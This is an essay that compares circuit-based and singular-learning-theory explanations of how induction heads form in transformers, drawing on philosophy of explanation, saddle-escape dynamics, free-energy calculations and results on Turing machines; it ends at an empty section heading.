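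A control could separate degeneracy from learning speed, at least in part. The researchers would also train the original network, rescaling each step according to the equation above and tracking the values $s$ and $v$ would have had. With very small steps and no noise, both networks would compute the same function throughout training and form their induction heads at the same time, although their LLCs could differ. Any further effect of degeneracy would have to come from noise, which lets a network move among nearby low-loss weights. The researchers could therefore add increasing amounts of random noise to both networks' weights and check whether the redundant network formed its heads later and later relative to the original.

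This test also has a confound, because noise in $s$ and $v$ does not change the head's output by the same amount as equal noise in $w$. The researchers would have to adjust the noise so that it changed both networks' outputs by the same average amount before they could attribute any remaining delay to degeneracy.

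## On which questions do the two accounts give rival answers?

The experiments on data and architecture have not separated the effect of degeneracy from the effect of learning speed. The circuit and geometric accounts are rivals on this point only if they answer the same question, and "Why did the model form induction heads?" can be read as several different questions.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that every why-question contains an implicit contrast. Someone who asks why the heads formed at step 8,500 may want to know why they formed at all, why they didn't form at step 2,000, or why they formed quickly. Peter Lipton added in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we must find a causal difference between the two cases.

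In Wang and Murfet's parentheses task, networks with the same architecture and training data learned different rules, Nested or Equal-Count. The networks all had the same loss landscape, so by Lipton's rule, the two rules' LLCs cannot explain why one network learned Nested while another learned Equal-Count. That difference must come from the random initialization or the order of the data. The LLCs could still explain why Nested is more common on one dataset than on another.

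| Question | Circuit account | Geometric account | Rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the trained model continue repeated text? | The induction circuit finds and copies the earlier continuation | No answer | No |
| Why does training reach this solution rather than another? | Copying lowers the loss, and training can build the circuit | The region around this solution has the lowest free energy | Sometimes |
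| Why does induction come after bigrams? | It needs more parts | It lowers the loss less for each unit of added LLC | Possibly |
| Why is the change sudden? | The parts speed up one another's learning | The posterior odds depend exponentially on free energy | Yes |
| Why does it happen at this step? | The starting weights, the data and the learning rate set the length of the wait | The free energies cross at a certain amount of data | Yes |

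Biologists sort questions in a similar way. In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler flew south from New Hampshire on a particular night. Shorter days and a cold front triggered the flight, and the species' evolutionary history explains why the bird responds to such triggers, so the two answers do not compete. Niko Tinbergen (1963) divided questions about animal behaviour further, into those about its mechanisms, its development in the individual, its survival value and its evolution.

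Circuit analysis and singular learning theory are both used to study how mechanisms develop. Singh and colleagues clamped activations to find out why induction heads form suddenly, which the free-energy theory is also meant to explain. For the first question in the table, the work can be divided, with circuit analysts explaining the mechanism and singular learning theory explaining its history. We cannot learn from an LLC curve that a head matches the current token against a record of previous tokens, or from a wiring diagram of the finished circuit how training produced it.

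### Why induction comes after bigrams

According to circuit analysts, induction comes after bigrams because it takes two steps through the network instead of one. For simple networks, the order of learning also follows from the strength of the patterns in the data. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves that a two-layer linear network with very small starting weights learns the strongest link between inputs and outputs first, then the next strongest, and so on. If $\rho$ is the starting size and $\sigma$ the strength of a link, the network learns that link at a time of about

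$$t \approx \frac{\log(1/\rho)}{2\sigma}.$$

A link twice as strong therefore takes half as long. Between these events, the network stays near a saddle point, a pattern that researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

The free-energy theory gives another rule for the order in which solutions appear. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) show that when a Bayesian posterior moves through a series of solutions, each move must lower the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the move before, provided the lower-order terms are negligible. A move that lowered the loss by more per unit would have reduced the free energy with less data, so it would have come earlier.

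We can check this rule against the stages that Hoogland and colleagues found in their language model.

| Stage | Fall in loss | Change in LLC | Fall in loss per unit of added LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 2.33 | +26.4 | 0.088 |
| LM2 | 1.22 | +22.5 | 0.054 |
| LM3 | 0.18 | −1.57 | Not defined, because the LLC fell |
| LM4 | 0.40 | +8.62 | 0.046 |
| LM5 | 0.34 | +1.77 | 0.192 |

LM1, LM2 and LM4 come in the right order, but LM5, by far the most efficient stage, comes last. The mismatch is larger when we compare the stage boundaries directly. Moving from the end of LM1 to the end of LM5 lowers the loss by 0.068 per unit of LLC. The figure is 0.054 for stopping at the end of LM2, 0.067 for LM3 and 0.061 for LM4. A posterior that followed the two leading terms would therefore skip the intermediate boundaries and go directly from bigrams to the finished model.

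Multiplying all the LLC estimates by the same factor would not change this result, but uneven errors could, because 0.068 and 0.067 are very close. If the estimates are roughly right, the free-energy balance does not explain why the model passed through the intermediate stages. The circuit account does explain this, because the model has to build the parts before it can use them together.

### Leaving a saddle or tipping a balance

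The accounts conflict most clearly over why the change is sudden. In the product model, the earlier example in which several numbers have to multiply to 1, training stays near a saddle until the numbers, each speeding up the others' growth, have grown enough. In the free-energy theory, the posterior switches from one solution to another when the trade-off between fit and complexity begins to favor the new one. Changing the starting weights affects these two processes differently.

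Under gradient flow, the effect of halving the starting size depends on how many parts are multiplied together. The table gives the time each part takes to reach 0.9.

| Number of parts | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 49.9 | 199.9 |

With three parts the wait doubles, and with four it quadruples. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the same pattern holds for fully connected networks with smooth activations. If $r$ layers start at a small size $\varepsilon$ and the rest start at normal size, the network leaves its first plateau after a time proportional to

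$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=1), \qquad \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\Gamma}\ \ (r=2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\varepsilon^{\,r-2}}\ \ (r\ge 3).$$

Here $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the inputs correlate with the correct outputs, so doubling $\Gamma$ halves the wait. The network's total depth affects only the constant factor. Their experiments agree closely with the theory, but they did not study transformers. Barez and colleagues note that researchers have not fully established how saddle-to-saddle dynamics relates to the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers.

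The free-energy formula does not apply to this plateau, because it describes the region around a local minimum and the plateau is at a saddle. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) states this condition explicitly. A saddle always has points of lower loss nearby. In the three-part model, for example, the loss at the saddle is 0.5, but if each number can be as large as 0.5, the lowest loss in the region is 0.383, at a corner. With more data, the posterior probability within the region would move to that corner. We therefore cannot give the plateau a fixed loss and LLC to compare with those of the solution.

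We can still calculate the posterior directly. Weights near the saddle have a loss about 0.5 higher than the solutions, so each data point multiplies their relative probability by $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. After 20 data points, their relative probability has fallen by a factor of about 22,000, while the volume of good solutions has shrunk by a factor of only about 4.5. The posterior therefore leaves the plateau almost at once, and the calculation does not involve the starting size.

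A defender of the Bayesian picture could answer that the prior should match the distribution of starting weights. Suppose each of the $r$ numbers has a bell-curve prior centred on zero with width $s$. For a given product $p$, the most probable weights are all equal, and the negative logarithm of their posterior density is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{n}{2}(1-p)^2 + \frac{r}{2s^2}\,p^{2/r}.$$

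Multiplying this expression by $s^2$ shows that the best value of $p$ depends on $n$ and $s$ only through $ns^2$. Halving $s$, the width of the prior, therefore quadruples the data needed for the posterior to make the same move, however many parts there are. With three parts, the posterior jumps away from zero after about 250 data points when $s=0.1$ and about 1,000 when $s=0.05$. Gradient flow takes only twice as long for the same change in $s$.

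With two or three parts, the Bayesian prediction differs from the saddle prediction whether it uses a fixed prior or a matching one. With one part, there is no plateau and the size of the starting weights hardly matters, as the fixed-prior version also implies. With four parts, the matching-prior version happens to give the right factor. Researchers could run a similar test on induction heads by training the same transformer from starting weights of several sizes. They would have to allow for the normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream and may hide much of the change in size.

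### When Bayesian and gradient-descent transitions coincide

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of transition in one small network. Their autoencoder compresses six input numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six. Each input has two weights, which we can draw as an arrow in a plane. The arrows tend to form regular polygons, so the researchers could classify the solutions and calculate the exact loss and LLC for several of them.

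| Arrangement | Loss | LLC | Data at which the posterior should prefer it to the pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | – |
| Pentagon with one positive bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | About 1,600 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | About 600 |

Chen and colleagues predicted that the posterior would switch from the pentagon to the hexagon at 601 data points. When they sampled the posterior for datasets of different sizes, it switched between 600 and 700. The theory's two leading terms alone put the switch at about 445. The accurate prediction also included a correction for the prior, which assigns slightly lower probability density to the hexagon because its weights are larger.

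Chen and colleagues then trained the network by gradient descent. The network spent long periods near the arrangements they had classified and moved quickly between them, and its estimated LLC rose at each move. But it never went from the pentagon to the hexagon. They point out that a high barrier between two arrangements can stop gradient descent from moving between them without stopping the posterior from shifting from one to the other.

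"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker connection, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever gradient descent moves between two solutions, the posterior also switches between them at some amount of data. The paper's calculations supported this for most of the observed moves and were inconclusive for two. In those two cases, the posterior would switch at small amounts of data, where the formula is least reliable.

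One of the supported moves shows how little the hypothesis implies about timing. In some runs, the network went from the plain pentagon to the pentagon with one positive bias. The second arrangement has the higher posterior probability only above about 1,600 data points, but Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000. At that size, the loss, LLC and prior terms make the plain pentagon about 30 times as probable, so gradient descent moved to a less probable region.

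The loss formula gives a simpler description of this move. The sixth input's arrow has length zero, and changing its bias does not affect the loss while the bias is negative. Once the bias passes zero, the loss falls until the bias reaches 1/12. A network with this bias near zero can therefore lower its loss without crossing a barrier.

Chen and colleagues also trained on the same 1,000 examples for thousands of epochs, or passes through the data. The posterior for a fixed dataset does not change between epochs, so a growing amount of data cannot explain when the network moved. A Bayesian explanation of the timing would need a rule that converts training steps into an effective amount of data.

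Later work has extended the theory but has not supplied a complete rule of this kind. Elliott and colleagues proved a version of the free-energy formula for reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They tested it on a simulated mouse searching a grid for cheese. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then learned to head for the top-left corner, where the cheese often was, and finally went straight to the cheese. As they had predicted, its performance improved in steps and the estimated LLC rose at each step. In the last phase, the estimated LLC gradually fell in every run, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

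But the prediction was only qualitative, and the saddle explanation also predicts plateaus and sudden improvements. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect gradient descent to Bayesian statistics more directly by modelling long training runs as diffusion through a porous material whose structure depends on the learning coefficient. Its experiments support the model, but it leaves adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight, to future work.

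### Jumps driven by noise

Degeneracy could also affect the timing of a change by making a minimum harder to leave. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, derive how long random noise takes to push a network over a barrier from one minimum to another that is equally good. For $d$ weights, a barrier of height $h$ and noise of strength $\varepsilon$, the average wait is approximately

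$$C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-d/2}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}\,e^{h/\varepsilon},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the starting minimum. A more degenerate minimum holds the network for longer. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, lowering $\lambda$ by 1 makes the wait 100 times longer. The barrier usually matters more, since raising $h$ from 0.10 to 0.15 makes the wait about 150 times longer.

Here degeneracy affects the dynamics, which the free-energy formula alone does not establish. But the result covers a different event from the one in the product model, where the network can leave the plateau without noise. It also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise in ordinary training. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* studies another effect of degeneracy, in which noise moves the weights along a connected set of equally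 good solutions.

Repeated training runs can help distinguish a noise-driven jump over a high barrier from a slide away from a saddle. If noise has to push the network over a barrier, the waiting time typically varies between runs by about as much as its average. If the network slides away from a saddle, and its starting size is fixed, it should leave at nearly the same time in every run. Aoyama and colleagues trained networks with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three random seeds for each, and found that the time at which induction heads emerged varied little between seeds, which is hard to reconcile with a rare jump over a barrier.

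### What the batch size reveals about timing

Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads emerge also lets us compare the two accounts' predictions about batch size. In the simplest Bayesian picture, the switch happens after a fixed amount of data, so doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps it takes. Without noise, a network leaves a saddle after a fixed number of steps at a given learning rate, so batch size should make no difference to the number of steps.

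| Effect of doubling the batch size | Training steps needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switch at a fixed amount of data | Half as many | The same |
| Leaving a saddle without noise | The same | Twice as many |
| Aoyama and colleagues' formula | 23% fewer | 55% more |

The measured effect lies between the two predictions, somewhat closer to the saddle prediction. Noise could explain why it differs from the saddle prediction. Smaller batches give noisier gradients, and some optimisers divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, so noise would shrink the useful part of the step. A Bayesian could argue that large batches contain redundant information and so count as less data than their size suggests. Both explanations are plausible, but someone would have to derive the exponent of 0.37 from one of them before the formula could count as evidence for it.

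Results on context length seem to conflict within the circuit account. Muşat and colleagues proved that an induction head takes longer to form when the context contains more pairs, but Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads emerged in fewer steps when contexts were longer. They explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but also provides more tokens per step and, in ordinary text, more repetition. These benefits apparently outweighed the extra difficulty in their language models. No induction heads formed during the run when contexts had 16 tokens or fewer.

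They also studied what kind of repetition induction heads need. They generated text in which they controlled how often a token reappeared and how often the same token followed it as before, which they call reliability. Reliability mattered more than twice as much as how often tokens reappeared. According to their fit, the heads needed a reliability of about 37% to form when reappearing tokens made up 10% of the text, and about 89% when they made up 1%.

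This result fits both accounts. Unreliable repetition weakens the learning signal to the parts of a circuit, and it also reduces the improvement in loss that has to offset a higher LLC. Both explanations imply that the boundary should move with longer training, so finding this shift would not distinguish them.

### The dispute over S-shaped curves

*Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (Järviniemi, 2024) presented the stages of Hoogland and colleagues' language model as evidence that the theory applies to real training. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that a simpler idea already explained them. When a task needs several components at once, its loss curve is S-shaped, with a plateau, a rapid fall and a levelling off. On the critic's account, the model had to learn to use token positions, then to attend to the previous token, before it could perform induction. The critic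 added that almost any test for large changes in the network would have detected these stages.

Singh and colleagues tested essentially this explanation by clamping. Supplying some of the components from the start shortened or removed the plateau, as the explanation implies. Nobody has reported a comparable prediction from the free-energy theory for those runs.

A mathematician who works on singular learning theory replied that the free-energy formula had led him to expect a less obvious pattern, with stages in which the loss stays nearly constant while the LLC falls. He predicted these stages in 2023, and the later experiments found one in the language model and two in the linear-regression model. He argued that researchers would not have known in advance which of thousands of other measurements would reveal the stages.

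The regression model supports him. During LR3 and LR4 the loss fell by only 0.12 over 280,000 steps, while the estimated LLC fell by 56. The language model fits less well, because in LM3 the loss fell by 0.18 in 2,000 steps, nearly twice as fast as during LM4, when the induction heads appeared. A stage of this kind adds to the idea of S-shaped curves, which concerns only how the loss changes. But it does not help explain the sudden formation of induction heads, because the LLC rose during that change.

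### Can both explanations be complete?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued in *Mechanism, Purpose, and Explanatory Exclusion* (1989) that an event cannot have two explanations that are both complete and independent of each other. If the mutual dependence of a circuit's parts fully explains why the loss fell suddenly, nothing is left for a separate free-energy explanation to explain.

The most common way to reconcile the two accounts is to say that they explain different contrasts. This works for the question of how the finished circuit operates, but both accounts are also meant to explain why the change was sudden rather than gradual. Another way is to say that both explanations are incomplete, so each can contribute to a fuller one as long as they are compatible. Multiplication between the circuit's parts explains why there is a plateau, but the plateau's length also depends on the starting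 weights, the data and the optimiser. The free-energy theory needs a link between data points and training steps.

Kim also considered overdetermination, in which each of two separate causes would have been enough to produce the effect. The product model rules this out for its own plateau, because a favourable free energy is not enough to make the network leave it. With a fixed prior, the posterior favours the solutions after a few data points, yet gradient flow from small starting weights stays on the plateau for a long time. Similarly, graphite is more stable than diamond at room temperature and pressure, but the reaction is too slow for a diamond to turn into graphite within a human lifetime.

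Kim's principle also allows two explanations of one event if one depends on the other. The circuit explanation of the plateau and the description of it as a saddle are related in this way, because the multiplication between the circuit's parts creates the saddle. With three or more parts, the saddle is highly degenerate, so degeneracy helps to explain the long wait. Circuit analysis therefore conflicts with the free-energy explanation of the timing, but not with every explanation based on the landscape's shape.

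## Are the two accounts levels of one explanation?

The circuit and geometric accounts fit some scientific meanings of "level" much better than others. The landscape depends on the circuit in at least one respect, because multiplication between the circuit's parts creates the saddle where training stalls. Temperature depends on the motion of molecules in a similar way, and physicists treat that as a relation between levels.

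### Three meanings of "level"

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can understand a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register computes sums because a shopper owes the sum of the prices. It may add the digits from right to left, carrying when needed, and it can do this with gears or transistors.

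At the computational level, an induction head continues repeated text because doing so lowers the loss. Its algorithm is to find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed, and the weights of particular heads implement it. The circuit account covers the algorithm and the implementation, but the LLC has no obvious place in Marr's scheme. It measures how much the implementation could vary before performance suffered, which Marr's levels don't cover. It also doesn't describe the steps of an algorithm, and two networks that compute the same thing can have different LLCs, as the earlier example with loss $u^2v^4$ showed.

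In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver defined levels differently, by composition. When a mouse learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map, neurons in the hippocampus strengthen their connections, and receptors on those neurons open. Each of these activities is a working part of the one before it. An attention head is a working part of an induction circuit in the same sense. The LLC isn't a part of anything, but researchers can estimate it for a whole network or for one head, and circuit analysts can also describe either, so neither account is at a higher level of composition than the other.

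Temperature is also a level in another sense, because it is a coarse description that leaves out most of what the molecules are doing. The LLC is a coarse description of a network's weights, since a huge number of weight settings share any given value, and so is a wiring diagram. But the LLC is not a coarser description of the circuit. Two networks of the same design can have the same wiring diagram and different LLCs, because the diagram leaves out how much freedom the remaining weights have. Neither description can be worked out from the other, although the geometry of the loss landscape helps to explain which circuit forms.

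### Can a landscape explain anything without a mechanism?

Philosophers of neuroscience have argued about this using an experiment on finger movements. A person who moves both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speeds up will suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. Haken, Kelso and Bunz modelled the switch in 1985 with a landscape,

$$V(\phi) = -a\cos\phi - b\cos 2\phi,$$

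where $\phi$ is the phase difference between the two hands' muscles. Parallel movement, at $\phi=\pi$, sits in a valley as long as $b/a$ is above 1/4. The model assumes that $b/a$ falls as the fingers speed up. Below 1/4 that valley becomes a hilltop, and only the valley for mirror-image movement is left.

In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), Kaplan and Craver argue that the finger model describes the switch but does not explain it. For them, a model explains only as far as its variables correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of a mechanism, and its equations to causal relations among them. Nothing in the finger model stands for a neuron. Chemero and Silberstein had taken the opposite view in *After the Philosophy of Mind* (2008), where they held that a model explains a behaviour if it describes it accurately and predicts what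 would have happened under other conditions, even if it identifies no mechanism.

Loss landscapes do better on Kaplan and Craver's test than the finger model does. A landscape's coordinates are the network's weights, and its slope determines each training step, so the saddle explanation of the plateau passes. The free-energy explanation passes only in part. The loss and the LLC are real properties of the network, but the trade-off between them describes a Bayesian posterior, and nobody has shown what corresponds to it in gradient descent.

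Chemero and Silberstein's standard doesn't require such a correspondence, but it does require accurate predictions. The free-energy formula's two leading terms predict that induction heads form far earlier in the language model's training than they actually do. The formula currently fails to explain this timing on either view, so we don't have to settle the philosophical dispute to judge it on this point.

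Defenders of topological explanation think that some facts follow from a system's overall structure, whatever its parts are doing. In *Topological Explanations and Robustness in Biological Sciences* (2010), Philippe Huneman discusses ecological networks in which a few species interact with many others and most interact with few. Random extinctions seldom break such networks apart, regardless of what the species are. Daniel Kostić, in *General Theory of Topological Explanations and Explanatory Asymmetry* (2020), adds that the fact to be explained must depend on the structure, so that a different structure would have changed that fact.

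The LLC can explain a network's robustness to changes in its weights without reference to any attention head. Urdshals and colleagues found that language models with lower LLCs tolerate coarser rounding of their weights. That tolerance follows from the volume of low-loss weights around the network. A mechanist could still ask why the volume is so large, and might find the answer in the circuit. But explaining this robustness is different from explaining the formation of induction heads.

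### One function behind both accounts

Ji and colleagues, who tested the two accounts against each other in Pythia-1B, make the best formal case for joining them. They point out that both accounts describe the same function, the response map, from a component's weights to the network's predictions. Circuit analysts ask how the network produces those predictions, and singular learning theorists ask which changes to the weights preserve them.

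Changing a head's weights is also equivalent to intervening on its activations. If we record what the altered head would output and insert that into the original network, its predictions match the altered network's exactly. But some interventions on activations aren't equivalent to any weight change, because a circuit analyst can insert activations that no setting of the head's weights would produce on those inputs.

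To connect the response map to the LLC, let $u$ be a change in the weights and $G(u)$ the list of resulting changes in the log-odds of the network's predictions. Ji and colleagues measure loss as the divergence $K(u)$ between the original predictions and the new ones, which makes every checkpoint a minimum by definition. Near $u=0$, $K(u)$ lies between two positive multiples of $\lVert G(u)\rVert^2$, so the two have the same LLC.

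The Jacobian of $G$ is the table of its first derivatives, and its rank $\rho$ is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the predictions. Suppose the rank is the same everywhere near $u=0$. We can then choose new coordinates $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ for the weights so that the predictions depend on only the first $\rho$ of them, and the loss behaves like

$$s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \cdots + s_\rho^2.$$

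Each of these quadratic directions adds 1/2 to the LLC and the other directions add nothing, so $\lambda = \rho/2$.

For example, suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and its output changes by $u+v$. The table of derivatives is $(1, 1)$ everywhere, so the rank is 1. In the coordinates $s=u+v$ and $t=u-v$, the loss $(u+v)^2$ becomes $s^2$, which doesn't depend on $t$, and the LLC is 1/2. In circuit terms, $t$ is a free direction because an increase in one part can cancel a decrease in the other.

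The result fails where the rank changes. If the output changes by $x^2$, the derivative $2x$ is zero only at $x=0$, so the rank drops to 0 there. Half the rank is then 0, but the loss is $x^4$ and the LLC is 1/4. Ji and colleagues show that this can happen in part of a network even when the rank is constant for the whole network. If the output changes by $y+x^2$, the rank is 1 everywhere and the LLC is 1/2. Freezing $y$ leaves only $x^2$, whose rank changes at $x=0$. Refined LLCs require this kind of freezing, so the formula may not apply to a single head even if it applies to its network.

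Even where the condition holds, the LLC can stay constant while a circuit forms. In the three-number model, the output is $abc$ and its derivatives are $bc$, $ac$ and $ab$. The rank is 1 when all three numbers are 0.1 and still 1 when they are all 1. The number of constraints therefore doesn't change, and by this definition the LLC is 1/2 throughout training, even though the circuit forms and almost all of the loss disappears.

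The strength of the constraint does change. If the three numbers all equal $x$, the total curvature of the loss is $3x^4$, which grows ten-thousandfold as $x$ goes from 0.1 to 1. An LLC estimate with the sampler settings used for the language model would therefore rise from almost zero to about 0.2, while the exact LLC stayed at 1/2. A rise in the estimated LLC could mean that a new circuit constrains more directions, or only that the network depends more strongly on directions it already used.

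A common response map shows that both accounts draw on the same function, but it doesn't derive either from the other, unlike the derivation that links temperature to molecular motion. Ji and colleagues describe when such a derivation would be possible. If a circuit analyst can list $R$ independent conditions that the weights must meet, and if breaking those conditions accounts for the whole rise in loss nearby, then $\lambda=R/2$. The three-number circuit has one condition, $abc=1$. For a real induction circuit, the analyst would have to count overlapping conditions only once and leave out information that a head stores but later layers never use. No one has yet made such a list for a transformer's induction heads.

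### Which changes count as changes to the circuit?

The rank also depends on which weight changes we allow. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) illustrates this with addition on a clock with $p$ hours. A model can store a separate list of scores for each of the $p^2$ pairs of numbers, or it can share one list across all pairs, in which an answer's score depends only on how far it is from the correct sum. Both methods can give identical predictions. Adding a constant to every score in a list has no effect, so each list has $p-1$ independent entries. The separate lists can therefore vary in $p^2(p-1)$ independent ways, and the shared list in only $p-1$.

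| Hours on the clock | Ways to vary separate lists | Ways to vary one shared list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 4 |
| 7 | 294 | 6 |
| 11 | 1,210 | 10 |

Lžičař then measured ranks in ordinary trained networks. When all the weights could vary, the ranks matched the middle column. When Lžičař counted only the part of each change that respected the shared rule, the ranks in the same networks matched the last column. Untrained networks gave the same values for 5 and 7 hours, so the ranks reflect which changes the researcher allowed, not what the network had learned.

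This limits how far we can read the LLC as a property of a circuit. We first have to decide which changes leave the circuit's organisation intact, and that takes knowledge of the circuit. Gradient descent, however, can change any weight in the network, including in ways that would break up a shared rule.

### What researchers have proved about Turing machines

It is hard to check whether the geometry reflects a trained network's full internal structure, because nobody knows that structure in advance. In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) therefore studied Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. A table of rules determines what the machine writes, which state it enters and which way it moves.

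Rule tables normally differ by whole entries, so there is no smooth landscape between them. Murfet and Troiani created one by supposing that each possible misreading $i$ of the table happens with a small probability $w_i$. Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of points in the run at which that one misreading would make the machine answer input $x$ wrongly. The probability of a wrong answer is then about $\sum_i w_i g_i(x)$. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

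$$H(w) \approx \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\big],$$

and the exact version of $H$ has the same LLC as the ordinary loss.

They use this to derive facts about the geometry directly from facts about the program. Suppose a machine sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with different rules. A misreading in one set of rules and a misreading in the other never affect the same input, so the product of their effects, $g_i g_j$, is always zero. The table of second derivatives then has blocks of zeros that correspond to the program's split into two branches.

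They also prove a result about error correction. If a machine with $d$ permitted kinds of misreading still answers correctly after any $C$ of them, then

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

A machine that can correct any single permitted misreading has an LLC of at most $d/4$, half the general limit of $d/2$. The permitted misreadings exclude errors in the last step that writes the answer, because no machine can correct them.

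In a worked example, a small machine checks whether a string contains the letter A. There are 30 ways to misread its table, but over two steps and six short inputs, the loss curves upward in only four directions. One of these is the misreading that makes the machine switch back to rejecting after it has found an A, an obvious way to cause a wrong answer.

Two machines can give the same answers but have different geometry, so a Bayesian posterior can favour one over the other. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism. Wang and Murfet extend it to neural networks by hypothesising that internal structures such as circuits leave traces in the posterior near a network's weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* similarly treats the neighbourhood of each set of weights as a "local Bayesian model" of the network.

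The proofs for Turing machines do not automatically apply to transformers. Murfet and Troiani point out that the geometry depends on how the simulator runs the program. If a simulator recognised part of a program and looked up the answer, the geometry would not reflect any of the structure in that part. They also expect that most ways of making programs continuous would produce no deep link between geometry and structure. They designed theirs so that small changes correspond to meaningful errors. Designers chose the transformer's parameterisation for ease of training, so whether small changes to its weights also correspond to meaningful errors has to be tested.

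### Different circuits with the same LLC

One objection to treating the LLC as a higher-level description of a circuit is that very different circuits can have the same LLC. Murfet and Troiani describe two machines that detect the letter A by following different rules, yet both have an LLC of 1/2 when only one particular misreading is possible.

Ji and colleagues give a sharper example. Two components with strengths $a$ and $b$ affect a prediction separately and also through their product, $\kappa ab$. At $a=b=0$, the LLC is 1 and the Fisher information is the same for every $\kappa$. But a circuit analyst would draw different circuits for $\kappa=0$ and $\kappa=3$, because the components act independently in the first case, while in the second, lowering both strengths by 1 has an extra effect of about 2.3 nats that doesn't occur when either is lowered alone.

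The usual reply is that the LLC is only one of many geometric measurements. Wang and Murfet propose describing a network by a long list of "structural coordinates", including LLC estimates and susceptibilities. Measuring refined LLCs on code separated the two induction heads whose values were almost equal on general text. In Ji and colleagues' example, the fourth-order terms of the loss depend on $\kappa$, so measuring them would also reveal the difference.

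Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, tested the reply on a large scale. They enumerated all 30.5 billion possible rule tables for a simple kind of machine with five states. About 19 million gave the right answers on 28 short test strings. After they ignored differences in rules that the machines never used, 38,019 distinct machines remained, all with identical behaviour on the test. For each machine, they estimated how the loss associated with each of 15 rules responds to a slight emphasis on each test string, which gives 420 susceptibilities per machine.

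They prove two theorems about these tables of susceptibilities:

- If the strings a machine accepts and the strings it rejects pass through different intermediate states, certain blocks of the table have a rank of at most 2.
- If swapping some symbols and states leaves a machine's rules unchanged, swapping the matching rows and columns leaves its table unchanged, provided the simulator and the data have the same symmetry.

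The measurements agreed with the first theorem in every machine. Whenever the blocks had low rank, the machine also kept accepted and rejected strings apart, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this converse. The predicted symmetries held approximately even with a simulator that didn't meet the second theorem's conditions.

So a large set of refined measurements can recover differences in structure even when behaviour is identical. But the researchers had to know a lot to find this structure. They divided the measurements by rule, and to find the low-rank blocks they sorted the columns by the machine's states and the rows by the correct answer. For a finer set of clusters, they found matching rules by trial and error. In a transformer, researchers similarly choose in advance to treat attention heads as the parts, and a circuit may not line up with the boundaries between heads.

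Lžičař's tests on transformers compiled from known programs show how much such choices matter. The compiler used two directions for a computation, and changes in their strengths predicted the effect of removing them almost perfectly. Predictions from other pairs of directions with known roles had errors of at least 67%. But Lžičař had defined the effect using the compiler's own directions, so the near-perfect fit is unsurprising. When the two directions in each candidate pair could be mixed freely, three of the four tests no longer picked out the right pair. At the network's final output, 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's.

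### A correspondence in place of a hierarchy

Wang and colleagues propose a correspondence between four kinds of structure, each with its own parts, and do not rank one account above the other. Induction provides an example of each kind of structure.

| Kind of structure | Example from induction |
|---|---|
| In the data | Sequences of tokens that repeat within a text |
| In the geometry | The refined LLCs of the induction heads |
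| In the learning process | The stage LM4, and the different times at which the two heads became useful |
| In the computation | The induction circuit |

They compare this to well-known correspondences in mathematics and computer science, such as the one William Howard described between proofs and programs. There, a proof that A implies B is a program that turns anything of type A into something of type B, and combining two proofs corresponds to combining two programs. Because the correspondence covers operations as well as objects, results about proofs can be translated into results about programs, and vice versa.

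The evidence for transformers doesn't reach that standard, and Wang and colleagues say only that they have begun to establish a correspondence. They have matched some parts of circuits with features of the geometry, such as a type of head with a shape of LLC curve, but they have no rule for translating the relations between parts. In an induction circuit, one head reads what another writes, and a full correspondence would specify the geometric relation that always accompanies this. The zero blocks in Murfet and Troiani's second derivatives are a small example of such a rule, but for Turing machines.

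A correspondence is also a weaker claim than a hierarchy of levels. It would let researchers infer a circuit from geometry without implying that either explains the other, just as Howard's result doesn't imply that proofs cause programs. Data would still differ from the other three, because they help determine the landscape before training begins.

### Waddington's landscape

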